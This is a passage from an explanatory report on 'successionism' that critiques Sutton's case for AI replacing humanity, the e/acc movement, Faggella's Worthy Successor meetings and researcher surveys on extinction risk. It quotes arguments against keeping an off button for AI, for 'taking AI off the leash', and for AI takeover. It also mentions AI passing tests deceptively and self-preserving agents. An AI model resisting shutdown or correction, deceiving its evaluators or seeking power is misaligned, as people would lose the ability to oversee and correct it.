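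Gaining power is also different from wiping out everyone else, and nothing in Sutton's four steps implies that AI will destroy humanity. At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said that there were "virtually zero" cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He was presumably not counting animals, since humans hunted the great auk to extinction, but he is right that a more intelligent species doesn't always destroy a less intelligent one.

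Sutton told Patel that all four steps seemed "clear and sure to happen". Even if each step is very likely, the conclusion isn't inevitable. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all four are true would be $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so succession would not happen about one time in three.

### Why it matters which successors we get

Even if succession is certain, that doesn't make it good. Death is certain too, and doctors still treat pneumonia. Tomasz, the imaginary employee who thinks replacement is unstoppable, could accept all four steps of the argument and be miserable about the conclusion. Sutton acknowledged this when he told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and that he was trying to be realistic and then ask how people should feel about it. This is hard to reconcile with the "unalloyed good" he had promised in Singapore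 three months earlier.

Sutton can't easily claim that intelligent beings always have good goals, though this would help his argument and Yudkowsky believed something like it as a teenager. Sutton told Patel that the reward an agent pursues is "arbitrary" and might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. Under McCarthy's definition, an agent that was brilliant at pursuing a worthless goal would still be intelligent, and according to the fourth step of Sutton's argument, it would gain power.

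Patel agreed with all four steps and still wasn't reassured. He pointed out that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though Nazis were human. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atom bombs. He also said that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think the world is now, and he thinks it's "pretty bad".

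The first answer doesn't address Patel's worry, because a peasant with no say in who rules him still has good reason to hope it won't be a tyrant. Patel replied to the second with another example. A Russian in the 1900s might have been right that the tsar was governing badly and that the country needed change, but he should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted before supporting them.

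Sutton then said that people should avoid a feeling of "entitlement" for having got here first. He thinks they should concentrate on their own lives and families, which they can control. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future must go the way they want, since different people want different futures and will end up fighting over them. But this criticism applies at least as well to anyone who builds superintelligence. If a company creates a machine that takes over the leading role in the world, the company has decided the future for everyone, including people who were concentrating on their own lives and families.

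### Are AIs like our children?

Sutton feels good about succession mainly because he thinks AIs would be our offspring. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he describes work on AI as "the natural continuation of what humans are". He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that "they're not us" and be horrified.

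If people can choose whether to see AIs as humanity's offspring, Sutton needs to give them a reason to do so that doesn't assume AIs already are our offspring. Moravec called machines our children because they would inherit human culture. That description fits Sutton's agents less well, because he wants them to learn from experience with as little built-in human knowledge as possible. They might later learn about human culture through experience, but learning about a culture isn't enough to make someone its child, since anthropologists also learn about the cultures they study.

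Sutton also uses the analogy to argue against controlling AI. In the Wall Street Journal essay quoted by Slashdot, he asked whether you would want a button that turned your child off for doing the wrong thing. Most parents would be appalled, partly because a child is conscious and has a life to lose, so the comparison works only if the AI is conscious too. Another reason is that parents have gentler ways to stop a child from doing harm, and the police can arrest a child who grows up to be dangerous. A superintelligent AI might be too powerful for anyone to arrest, so people could want an off button for it without wanting one for their child.

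Sutton's slides compare controlling AI to slavery. He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. By this definition, an AI that wants to help people isn't a slave. Sutton could reply that creating a being so that it will want to serve you is sinister. That worry is reasonable, but it's also about the people who build the machine, and leaving the machine free afterwards doesn't remove it.

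Patel thought the analogy supported the opposite conclusion. Good parents don't plan their son's whole career, but they teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm, in case he ends up with power. He suggested giving AI "robust and steerable and prosocial values" in the same spirit.

Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton agreed that parents teach general principles, and said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed. But he also said that children will always develop values that seem strange to their parents.

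In Singapore, Sutton had suggested changing the world that AIs grow up in rather than the AIs themselves, because people who grow up where it isn't rational to cooperate don't cooperate. He has a point, since a reinforcement learning agent learns from what its surroundings reward. But somebody also has to decide what counts as a reward. The engineers who build the agent must choose its equivalent of enjoying food or feeling pain, which parents can't choose for a baby, so they are shaping its values whether or not they do it carefully.

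The analogy also fails because children don't displace other families. They usually take over from their parents slowly, as the parents grow old, and live alongside other people's children. If one company's AIs replaced humanity, they would displace people who had no part in making them, along with those people's children. Even if the makers were happy to be replaced, that wouldn't entitle their AIs to replace everyone else.

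Sutton doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly. His closest answer is his condition that change should be voluntary. If he applied it strictly, a few researchers couldn't decide for everyone, and succession would have to wait until the people it affected had agreed. That agreement would be very difficult to get when, as he says, nobody can speak for humanity.

### Pride in a stage of the universe

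Sutton also asked Patel to "take the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Plants and animals are replicators, able to copy themselves without understanding how they work. People, for example, can have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. An engineer who understands intelligence can change it on purpose, and the minds she designs could design others. Sutton thinks humans should be proud of starting this. In its abstract, *The future of AI* urges people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

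Creating designed minds would certainly be a very important event, but important events can be terrible. In his slides, Sutton compares the scientific prize of AI to the splitting of the atom, and notes that the latter led to both atomic power and atomic bombs. A physicist could be proud of the discovery and horrified by Hiroshima. We would have to know what designed minds were like to know whether to be proud of them.

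The pride Sutton recommends also depends on people understanding the AI they create. He distinguishes designing a machine from having a child, and by that distinction, a company that produced superintelligence by training a huge network nobody understood would be doing something closer to having a child.

Sutton's history of the universe doesn't support the replacement of humanity either. Stars continued to exist after planets formed, and planets still exist now that there is life on them. Designed minds could begin a new stage of the universe while humans continued to live in it.

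### Who should be in control?

Sutton distrusts the people who want to control AI. At the Edmonton conference he listed limits on computing power, letters calling for a pause, and efforts to align AI with people's goals, and compared them with tariffs, economic sanctions, and restrictions on speech. He thinks fear drives all of these. In Singapore he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and warned that central authorities would take too much power and abuse it.

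Sutton prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines with different goals work together because each of them benefits. People trade with strangers every day without sharing a purpose, and Sutton argues that AIs and humans wouldn't need to share one either.

An authority strong enough to stop every AI project in the world might well be dangerous. But this is an objection to one way of preventing replacement, and it doesn't make replacement any better. Someone could oppose such an authority and still think the end of humanity would be a catastrophe.

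Sutton's hope for cooperation is also hard to reconcile with his fourth step. If power flows to the most intelligent, it might end up with one machine, which would be more centralised than any government. Sutton doesn't expect this. He told Sequoia that there will be many minds, and Javed added that no single system could learn everything because there are infinitely many things to learn. But even with many AIs, humans could be in trouble if the AIs cooperated only with one another. People trade with strangers who have something they want, and superintelligent machines might not want anything that humans could offer.

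Humans would then need laws and institutions to protect them, and Sutton calls for these in his slides. But an institution able to restrain the most powerful AIs would have to be more powerful than they are, and Sutton would have good reason to worry about who controlled it.

### Would Sutton accept the end of humanity?

When asked for the Wall Street Journal essay whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", which is close to Page's charge of speciesism, and that most species eventually go extinct. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe now, but he could imagine a time when they weren't. He thought wiping out humanity would be OK if it was "really true" that humans were stopping the universe from becoming as good as it could be.

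The condition matters when quoting Sutton, because it would be very hard to meet. He didn't say that humans are holding the universe back, or that they ever will. The universe is enormous, so AIs that wanted to improve it could start almost anywhere else. They would have to show that a few billion people on one planet were in the way, and that killing them was better than working around them. Somebody would also have to judge whether this was "really true", and the AIs would have a conflict of interest if they made that judgement themselves.

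Even so, it's startling that Sutton would accept extermination. A month earlier, he had told Patel that change should be voluntary, and people wouldn't agree to be exterminated. He may think the best possible universe would matter more than consent, or he may not have compared the two answers.

Sutton doesn't fit neatly into any of the four attitudes. Like Tomasz, he predicts that nobody can stop succession. He mostly agrees with Grace about the end of humanity, which he would tolerate under a condition but doesn't ask for. But when he tells people to feel pride and not to resist succession, he sounds more like Viktor, who wants AI to take over.

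Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told Lovely for the Jacobin article that Sutton's position gambles with humanity. This criticism applies even if Sutton is right that the light of humanity *can* go on without humans, and even if conscious, kind and curious machines would be worthy heirs, because the machines people actually build may not be like that. If they turned out to be unconscious, humanity would have died for nothing, and nobody would be left to try again. The researchers who took this risk would also be risking the lives of billions of people who hadn't agreed to it.

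Sutton could reply that the risk is small, since he told BetaKit that such concerns were "overblown". He also thinks trying to keep control is risky. He wrote in his slides, "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries." Bengio shares some of this fear and has warned, BetaKit reports, that AI agents programmed to preserve themselves could be catastrophic. But if superintelligent machines would be dangerous when people tried to control them, and might replace humanity when people didn't, that is also a reason not to build them.

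## Two movements: effective accelerationism and the Worthy Successor meetings

Sutton argues for succession as an individual, but two groups have also formed around the idea that intelligence need not stay human. Members of the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement want companies to build advanced AI as fast as possible. In the Worthy Successor project, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella asks what an AI would have to be like before people should hand the future to it. Samuel discusses both groups in her Vox report on successionism, but they give nearly opposite advice about how fast to build AI.

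### From physics to capitalism

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded e/acc, led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and then started the computing company Extropic, according to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. He wrote about e/acc under the name Beff Jezos until Forbes revealed who he was.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), one of the movement's founding texts, is a list of bullet points by Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and the pseudonymous bayeslord. It begins with the physics of heat and energy and ends with advice about AI. Verdon and bayeslord say they put the notes together quickly, so it is fairer to read the list as a sketch than as a proof.

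Verdon and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. When an outside source of energy keeps pushing on matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat. Living things do this very well. Grass captures sunlight, grows and releases heat, and it reproduces, so there is soon more grass doing the same. Verdon and bayeslord therefore treat evolution as a special case of England's principle.

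Intelligence comes next because it lets an organism adapt within its lifetime, while evolution takes many generations. An animal that learns where fruit ripens gets more energy than one that searches at random. Verdon and bayeslord suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence becomes large and complex enough, much as water freezes once it is cold enough.

They then apply the same idea to groups. A company or a state is a "meta-organism" made up of many people, and meta-organisms compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources tend to flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. So they regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea they trace to Nick Land, who wrote the founding text of accelerationism. They want to speed up this process and expect it to lead to a "technocapital singularity".

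The physics supports less of this than it seems to. Verdon and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy so spread out that nobody can use it). The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem about how likely a process is compared with the same process running backwards:

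$$\frac{P(\text{forwards})}{P(\text{backwards})} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the total entropy the process produces, and $k$ is a very small constant. Breaking an egg produces a lot of entropy, so the ratio is enormous, and nobody sees an egg put itself back together. But the theorem only compares breaking an egg with unbreaking it. To compare a future in which you break the egg with one in which you leave it in the fridge, you would also need to know how easily each future can get started. A match would produce more entropy by burning than by lying in its box, but it can lie there for decades.

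Producing entropy doesn't require intelligence either. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as human civilisation uses, and it has no mind. England's principle might help explain how life began, but it doesn't imply that matter will keep getting more intelligent.

The evolutionary part of the argument is stronger, although evolution doesn't always reward intelligence. Intelligence has helped humans spread, and clever companies often beat stupid ones, but bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without brains.

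### Why they want AI companies left alone

Verdon and bayeslord think governments should mostly let markets decide what to do with a new technology. They support this with a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, who showed that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. In a simple version,

$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} = \operatorname{Var}(w)$$

where $w$ is the growth rate of each type and $\bar{w}$ is the average. Suppose that firms making up half of an industry grow by 10% a year and the rest don't grow at all. The average growth rate is 5% and the variance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so the average rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, as the growing firms come to make up more of the industry. If a regulator somehow made every firm grow at 5%, the variance would be zero and the average would never improve.

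They add that regulators can't see enough of a complicated society to steer it and rely on models simple enough for people to understand. A system run from the top also has no protection if the people at the top are corrupt.

This argument supports experimenting with restaurants better than it supports experimenting with superintelligence, which could kill everyone, including the people running the other experiments. When a restaurant fails, its customers eat somewhere else and other owners learn from the mistake. Similarly, in Fisher's theorem the average improves only if the unsuccessful types shrink while the others carry on.

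"Fitness" in the theorem also means only growth. A company that sells an addictive drug may be extremely fit, but most people would still want a regulator to stop it.

### What happens to biological humans

Verdon and bayeslord write that, unlike transhumanism, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They say that some members, including Verdon, consider themselves posthumanists. These members think that consciousness must move into non-biological hardware to spread to the stars, and that building the technology for this is one of the best things anyone can do.

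Verdon and bayeslord don't call for killing anyone in the notes. Consciousness could also move into machines if people uploaded their own minds, though they don't say that humans must be the ones who move. Of the four imaginary employees, Verdon is closest to Viktor, since he wants non-biological minds to take over and would like it to happen sooner. Samuel, in her words rather than his, sums up his advice as developing AI as fast as possible "even at the expense of humanity".

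Verdon later appeared under his own name on the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast, and the episode notes described e/acc more mildly, as a cultural counterforce to "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and to degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink. Someone could agree with this description and still be horrified by human extinction. But it doesn't contradict what Verdon wrote about the biological substrate, so it looks like a change of emphasis rather than a retraction.

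The notes also address one worry about being replaced, that the machines might be "zombies", intelligent but with no experiences. Verdon and bayeslord think nobody needs to worry about this, because conscious minds would outcompete zombies. They would be right only if consciousness gave a mind some practical advantage that an unconscious machine couldn't get in another way. Nobody knows whether it does, but programs already play chess very well, and few people think they are conscious.

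Verdon and bayeslord also argue that humans would never have existed if every one of our ancestor species had been scared of evolutionary forks. But both branches of a fork can survive, as with chimpanzees and humans, which descend from the same apes.

The essay *Why I am not a successionist* also points out that our ape ancestors gradually turned into us, so their descendants are alive today. Suppose instead that chimps had raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas became very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet. The chimps would have been replaced by animals that were not their descendants, and it would be odd to tell them that evolution had always worked this way. AI systems would be more like the llamas unless they are our offspring, which neither Moravec nor Sutton has shown.

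### Who agrees with Verdon?

Several wealthy people have associated themselves with e/acc. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me." Samuel cites these examples as evidence that successionism has powerful supporters.

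But none of it shows that these men want AI to replace humanity. Altman's post is a boast about speed, and in May 2026 he wrote that he wanted AI to elevate people, not replace them. Tan may have invested in Extropic, which hopes to build the world's most efficient computers, because he thinks it will make money. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* also names the founders of two software companies and a former US official as admirers, and says some of them use the label as a sign of solidarity. It adds that e/acc is clearer about what it opposes than about what it supports. The movement mainly opposes AI safety, the field that studies the dangers of AI, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

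Technology investors have many reasons to oppose people who want to slow AI down, and most are unrelated to the fate of humanity. Andreessen and Tan might not fit any of the four attitudes, because all four employees expect AI to replace us, while an investor may only expect it to be useful and profitable.

Politics may also attract some people. The notes end by praising "network states", new communities that would write their own laws and compete for members. Balaji Srinivasan, who promotes that idea, has invested in Verdon's company. Samuel argues that several of these backers want to escape the control of democratic governments, and that their closeness to the Trump administration has given successionists real political power. She is right that the backers' private views may not matter much. If building superintelligence quickly would lead to replacement, an investor who funds it does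 the same damage whether or not they want that outcome.

### Should people help the universe along?

Verdon and bayeslord say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". This can only mean that the universe tends in a certain direction, since it doesn't literally want anything. They need a further reason to think people should push it that way.

A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer. Instead, he tells her that it is the will of the universe for her to die, so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. He spends the appointment describing how nitrogen moves through soil, which is all true but gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

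Verdon could reply that the doctor has misunderstood e/acc. A living woman gives off about 100 watts of heat and a corpse almost none, so by e/acc's own standard the doctor should cure her. A different example avoids this objection. Suppose someone offers to replace the hospital with a data centre that uses far more electricity. If capturing and using up energy is what matters, the doctor should agree, even though few patients would.

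Verdon and bayeslord avoid this conclusion in the notes by switching from *entropy* to *utility*. They first write that matter captures free energy and converts it to entropy, which is what the physics is about. When they later describe the will of the universe, they write that civilisations convert free energy to utility, which in ordinary English means something useful or valuable. People have good reason to want more utility, but no theorem in physics shows that the universe tends to produce it.

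A commenter on another essay, *Alignment and succession*, gives a good test for this kind of mistake. If your mathematics implies that a uniform cloud of gas has the greatest possible value, you should be extremely suspicious of the mathematics.

e/acc has a better argument that doesn't need the universe to want anything. Verdon and bayeslord warn that a civilisation that tries to stay the same will eventually lose to one that adapts. This is a practical reason to keep changing, and it may be right. But people usually adapt in order to survive. Someone who lets AI replace humanity so that humanity won't lose to its competitors has lost anyway.

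If the tendency were as strong as the notes suggest, it would also be unclear why anyone should help it. Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence, which may be the most accurate description of it. Religious believers often work for an outcome they think is certain, because they want to be on the right side of it. Samuel and the podcast host Sean Illing have discussed how successionism borrows from older religious ideas about salvation.

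### Faggella's flame

Faggella compares consciousness, by which he means the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame. He thinks it may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. In his comparison, humanity is a torch that carries the flame now but may not be the best one. He asks whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss that we can't imagine. He told his audience in New York that people could keep asking questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic ones instead.

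A worthy successor must therefore be conscious, since an unconscious machine would have no flame to carry. It must also be able to spread the flame and create forms of value beyond those humans know, which a conscious robot with the mind of a contented sheep could not do. On this view, intelligence matters because it helps the successor do these things.

These requirements are much better than e/acc's, because Faggella says directly what he thinks is valuable instead of trying to derive it from thermodynamics. They also exclude some machines that would do very well in a competition. Faggella would regard it as a disaster if an unconscious AI took over the galaxy.

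But one torch can light another without going out, so the image doesn't show that humanity should end. Faggella would need to add that the universe has too little room or energy for both humanity and its successor, which is hard to believe for a very long time to come. The image also suggests that people matter as containers for consciousness. Most people don't think about their friends this way, just as the parents in Panickssery's example wouldn't swap their daughter for a happier girl.

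### Why Faggella wants to go slowly

Faggella doesn't want anyone to build such an AI in a hurry. He wants to make sure first that AI is going in the right direction. *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* (Tangermann) quotes him telling Wired that his project is "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything". He has even discussed the idea with opponents of superintelligence, in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (Future of Life Institute, 2024). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) His conversation with the writer Robert Wright, *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), covered "succession scenarios to avoid", so he clearly doesn't think every successor would be acceptable.

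His caution follows from his values. Let $p$ be the probability that AI would be a worthy successor if people handed over the world today, and $q$ the probability if they first spent a century studying the problem. Let $s$ be the probability that civilisation gets through that century. Someone who cares only about passing on the flame should wait whenever

$$s \times q > p.$$

If $p$ is 10%, $q$ is 60% and $s$ is 80%, waiting gives a 48% chance of success, nearly five times $p$. A more wonderful successor would make both options better in the same proportion, so it wouldn't change the comparison. A century's delay would postpone the successor's achievements, but a century is very short compared with the age of a star. Anyone who also cares about the people alive today has a further reason to wait.

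Verdon could accept this reasoning but dispute the numbers. If competition reliably produces conscious minds, as he and bayeslord claim, then $p$ is already high and there is little to gain by waiting. The two movements agree that consciousness matters and that it doesn't need a human body. They differ mainly on the factual question of whether AI would turn out conscious and valuable without anyone making sure of it.

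Faggella wants to slow AI down but also gives talks on why it should inherit the universe, which is a slightly strange combination. An AI researcher might remember only the second view and feel better about a race that Faggella thinks is reckless.

### The meetings in San Francisco and New York

In June 2025, Faggella invited guests to a $30 million mansion in San Francisco to discuss what should come after humanity. He wrote on LinkedIn that they included the founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Faggella was promoting his own event, so his post is weak evidence of who was there and no evidence of what they believed.

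Tangermann, citing Wired's report, writes that speakers suggested AI could look for deeper values that humans haven't discovered yet. They also said people should teach machines to pursue "the good", or risk enslaving something that can suffer. Faggella drew on the philosophers Spinoza and Nietzsche and urged people to look for value that nobody has found yet.

He told Wired that he organised the party because people at the big AI companies know that AGI "is likely to end humanity", but their incentives stop them from talking about it. Employees might stay quiet because saying this in public could get them into trouble, or because they don't believe it, so we can't tell from their silence what they believe.

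The second meeting is better documented because Samuel attended it for Vox. Faggella held it at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees came from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy.

Samuel's promise to name only the keynote speakers probably made people more honest, as they knew their views were taboo, but it also keeps readers from knowing whether a guest designs AI systems or works in sales. Attending the meeting didn't mean agreeing with its ideas, since Samuel herself attended and thinks successionism is dangerous.

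The guests also disagreed with one another. Unlike the researcher who didn't mind if humans died out, a biologist thought humans should merge with AI. He told Samuel over drinks that people should ask AI to work out the best way to do this, then "take it off the leash" and let it control its own evolution. He said only a select group of humans would make it through.

Some humans would survive in the biologist's future, which may have made him sound more moderate, but he didn't say who would choose the survivors or what would happen to everyone else. His plan also gives people very little control, because they would ask for the best possible merger and an AI that could rewrite its own goals would decide what "best" meant.

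Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, was the dissenter among the speakers. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he said, insisting that this option was still available. Faggella called him brave for coming.

Carson's point answers several of the arguments for succession. If AI can stay a tool, then replacement isn't inevitable, and people can have better medicines without handing control of the world to AI. The obvious objection is the San Francisco speakers' worry about slavery. It would be wrong to use a conscious being as a tool, but that is a reason not to build conscious tools. A tool without a mind, such as a dishwasher, isn't a slave, and people don't wrong it by not giving it a mind.

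The harder problem for Carson is whether something much cleverer than its owners would remain a tool. He also needs companies to build only tools, even when they might make more money building something else.

### What AI researchers told Faggella

Faggella has also asked researchers his question one at a time on his podcast, *The Trajectory*. Sutton was the second guest in its series on worthy successors, which has at least thirty episodes, according to The Trajectory.

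Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed with Faggella in rejecting "meat chauvinism", the idea that a mind matters only if it is made of flesh. But Aaronson explains in *My podcast with Dan Faggella* that they disagreed about whether people could ever understand the values of a superintelligent AI.

Faggella thinks that such an AI's morality would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to a sea snail, and that people should make peace with this. Aaronson replied that some moral rules may be universal. Any advanced civilisation will discover that 5 is prime, and perhaps it will also discover the Golden Rule. But if he is wrong, and our descendants' values would be completely alien to us, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future and would rather just enjoy life while he can.

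Aaronson's reply is awkward for Faggella, who wants people to be willing to hand over the world for the sake of the values a successor would create. Aaronson argues that people can't want something if they have no idea what it is. Faggella answered in the post's comments that the Golden Rule is probably "a mammalian thing". He said he hoped Aaronson was right, because a universal morality might keep humans safe, but he wasn't very optimistic.

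Other guests have put different conditions on the future. Faggella called his interview with Aaronson *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, and his interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom *AGI That Saves Room for Us*. Both titles describe a future in which something human survives. The title of his interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, goes much further, but only on that condition. Lee Spector, who studies evolutionary computation at Amherst College, appeared in *The Next Phase of Evolution Is Artificial*, a forecast that even Irene, who dreads replacement, could agree with. A title is a poor guide to an hour of conversation, especially since podcast hosts like exciting titles.

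Two of the best-known researchers Faggella has interviewed are much more worried about losing control. In Faggella's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. Russell wants governments to set and enforce red lines. This would also suit Faggella, because no company can wait for a worthy successor while a rival keeps racing.

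Yoshua Bengio goes further and opposes building successors. He was the first guest in an earlier series of Faggella's, but he stated his objection most strongly to another interviewer, in *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*. He fears that somebody will build machines that are superior to us and care about what they want, not what we want. He thinks building them should be a crime, like cloning humans.

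This is much the same machine that Sutton sees as humanity's offspring. Bengio can oppose building it and still accept that it could be conscious, or even admirable. Many countries likewise forbid human cloning, even though a cloned child would be as valuable as any other.

### How could anyone tell that an AI was worthy?

If a company announces that it has built a worthy successor, somebody has to check the claim before humanity gives the successor control of the world, because there may be no way to take that control back.

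Faggella's view of morality makes the job harder. If a superintelligent AI's values would be as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a sea snail's, we couldn't judge them by looking at them, just as a sea snail can't tell whether a person wants to protect it or eat it. If an AI did something that looked monstrous, we might be unable to say whether it was wiser than us or had bad values.

People could try to test for consciousness instead, but nobody knows how. Aaronson has speculated that human minds are special because nobody can copy them exactly, predict them or rewind them to an earlier state. Programs on ordinary computers would fail this test, since anyone with access to a program can copy it and rerun it from the same point.

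Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, objected in the comments on Aaronson's post. She argued that people judge whether their friends are conscious by how those friends behave, and that they did so long before anyone had heard of quantum physics. Aaronson said he would change his mind if the evidence went against him. Kosoy asked what evidence could change his mind, given that nobody can measure consciousness.

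Kosoy imagined an evil scientist who steals a baby at night, replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one he has written down, and returns her before morning. The baby grows up, becomes a computer scientist, marries and has three children. The scientist could in principle copy her at any time. Kosoy asked whether the woman's husband, if he found out, should stop thinking of her as a person, and almost everyone would say no.

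Behaviour is a bad test for AI, though Kosoy is right that we mostly rely on it. Today's chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a chatbot could learn to produce the same descriptions whether or not it felt anything. An AI that wanted power would also have a good reason to behave well until the test was over.

Even a good test could easily mislead people if worthy AIs were rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 advanced AIs is worthy and that a test gives the right answer 95% of the time. For every 10,000 AIs that take it, 95 of the 100 worthy ones will pass, but so will 495 of the 9,900 unworthy ones. An AI that passes then has only about a 16% chance of being worthy:

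$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 0.16$$

Faggella told Aaronson he hoped that some fundamental moral truth would protect us, but he admitted that he didn't have much confidence in this, and he didn't offer a test. His more practical answer is to slow down, so that people can learn what consciousness is and what makes it valuable before they build something they can't switch off. That is sensible, but it means that nobody can currently say whether an AI has met his conditions. Until somebody can, anyone who takes those conditions seriously should want AI to remain a tool, as Carson does.

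## How common acceptance of replacement is among AI researchers

Nobody knows how many AI researchers would accept AI replacing humanity. Survey teams have asked thousands of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but no published survey with a sound sample seems to have measured how many would find this replacement acceptable.

A poll of Faggella's podcast guests, or of the people who come to his events about worthy successors, could badly overstate acceptance of replacement, because they come out of interest in the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The two groups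 answered more than two years apart and in slightly different formats, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

The surveys with the best samples are about the risk of human extinction, but people often cite them as evidence of whether researchers would accept humanity's replacement.

### What AI Impacts asked in 2023

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest of these surveys, from the autumn of 2023. The team contacted people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. That was about 15% of those contacted, a normal rate for a large survey of experts. Most groups the team compared replied at similar rates, but the team couldn't check whether people who would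 welcome replacement were more likely to reply, since nobody knows who those people are.

Grace and colleagues gave different questions to random subsets of respondents, partly to keep the survey short and partly to find out how much the wording mattered. If two random groups give very different answers to differently worded questions, the wording is probably the cause.

Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

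| What the respondent gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

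The median for extinction from losing control of AI (second row) is twice the median for extinction from AI advances overall. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No single respondent gave inconsistent answers, because nobody saw both questions. Respondents may have found the catastrophe easier to imagine when the question described how it would happen, just as people may think a flood caused by an earthquake is more likely than a flood.

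Grace and colleagues also asked a broader question about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to assume that such machines would exist one day, then asked them to divide 100% probability among several possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

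Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the way AI Impacts framed the extinction questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to criticism of its method by pointing out that everyone who completed the survey considered outcomes like extinction in two ways, and that all four versions of the question produced similar answers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the team picked one unusual wording, but it doesn't address the worry that any question about extinction makes extinction seem more likely, because all four versions mention it.

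### The figures from December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its website presents them under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

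The median answer to the broadest extinction question had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median exaggerates the change because many respondents write 5% or 10% and few write 7%, so it can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%. If about 25 of that 51% had written 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

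Researchers also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance of doom at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, with answers as high as 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. With answers this far apart, the average doesn't describe a typical researcher's view.

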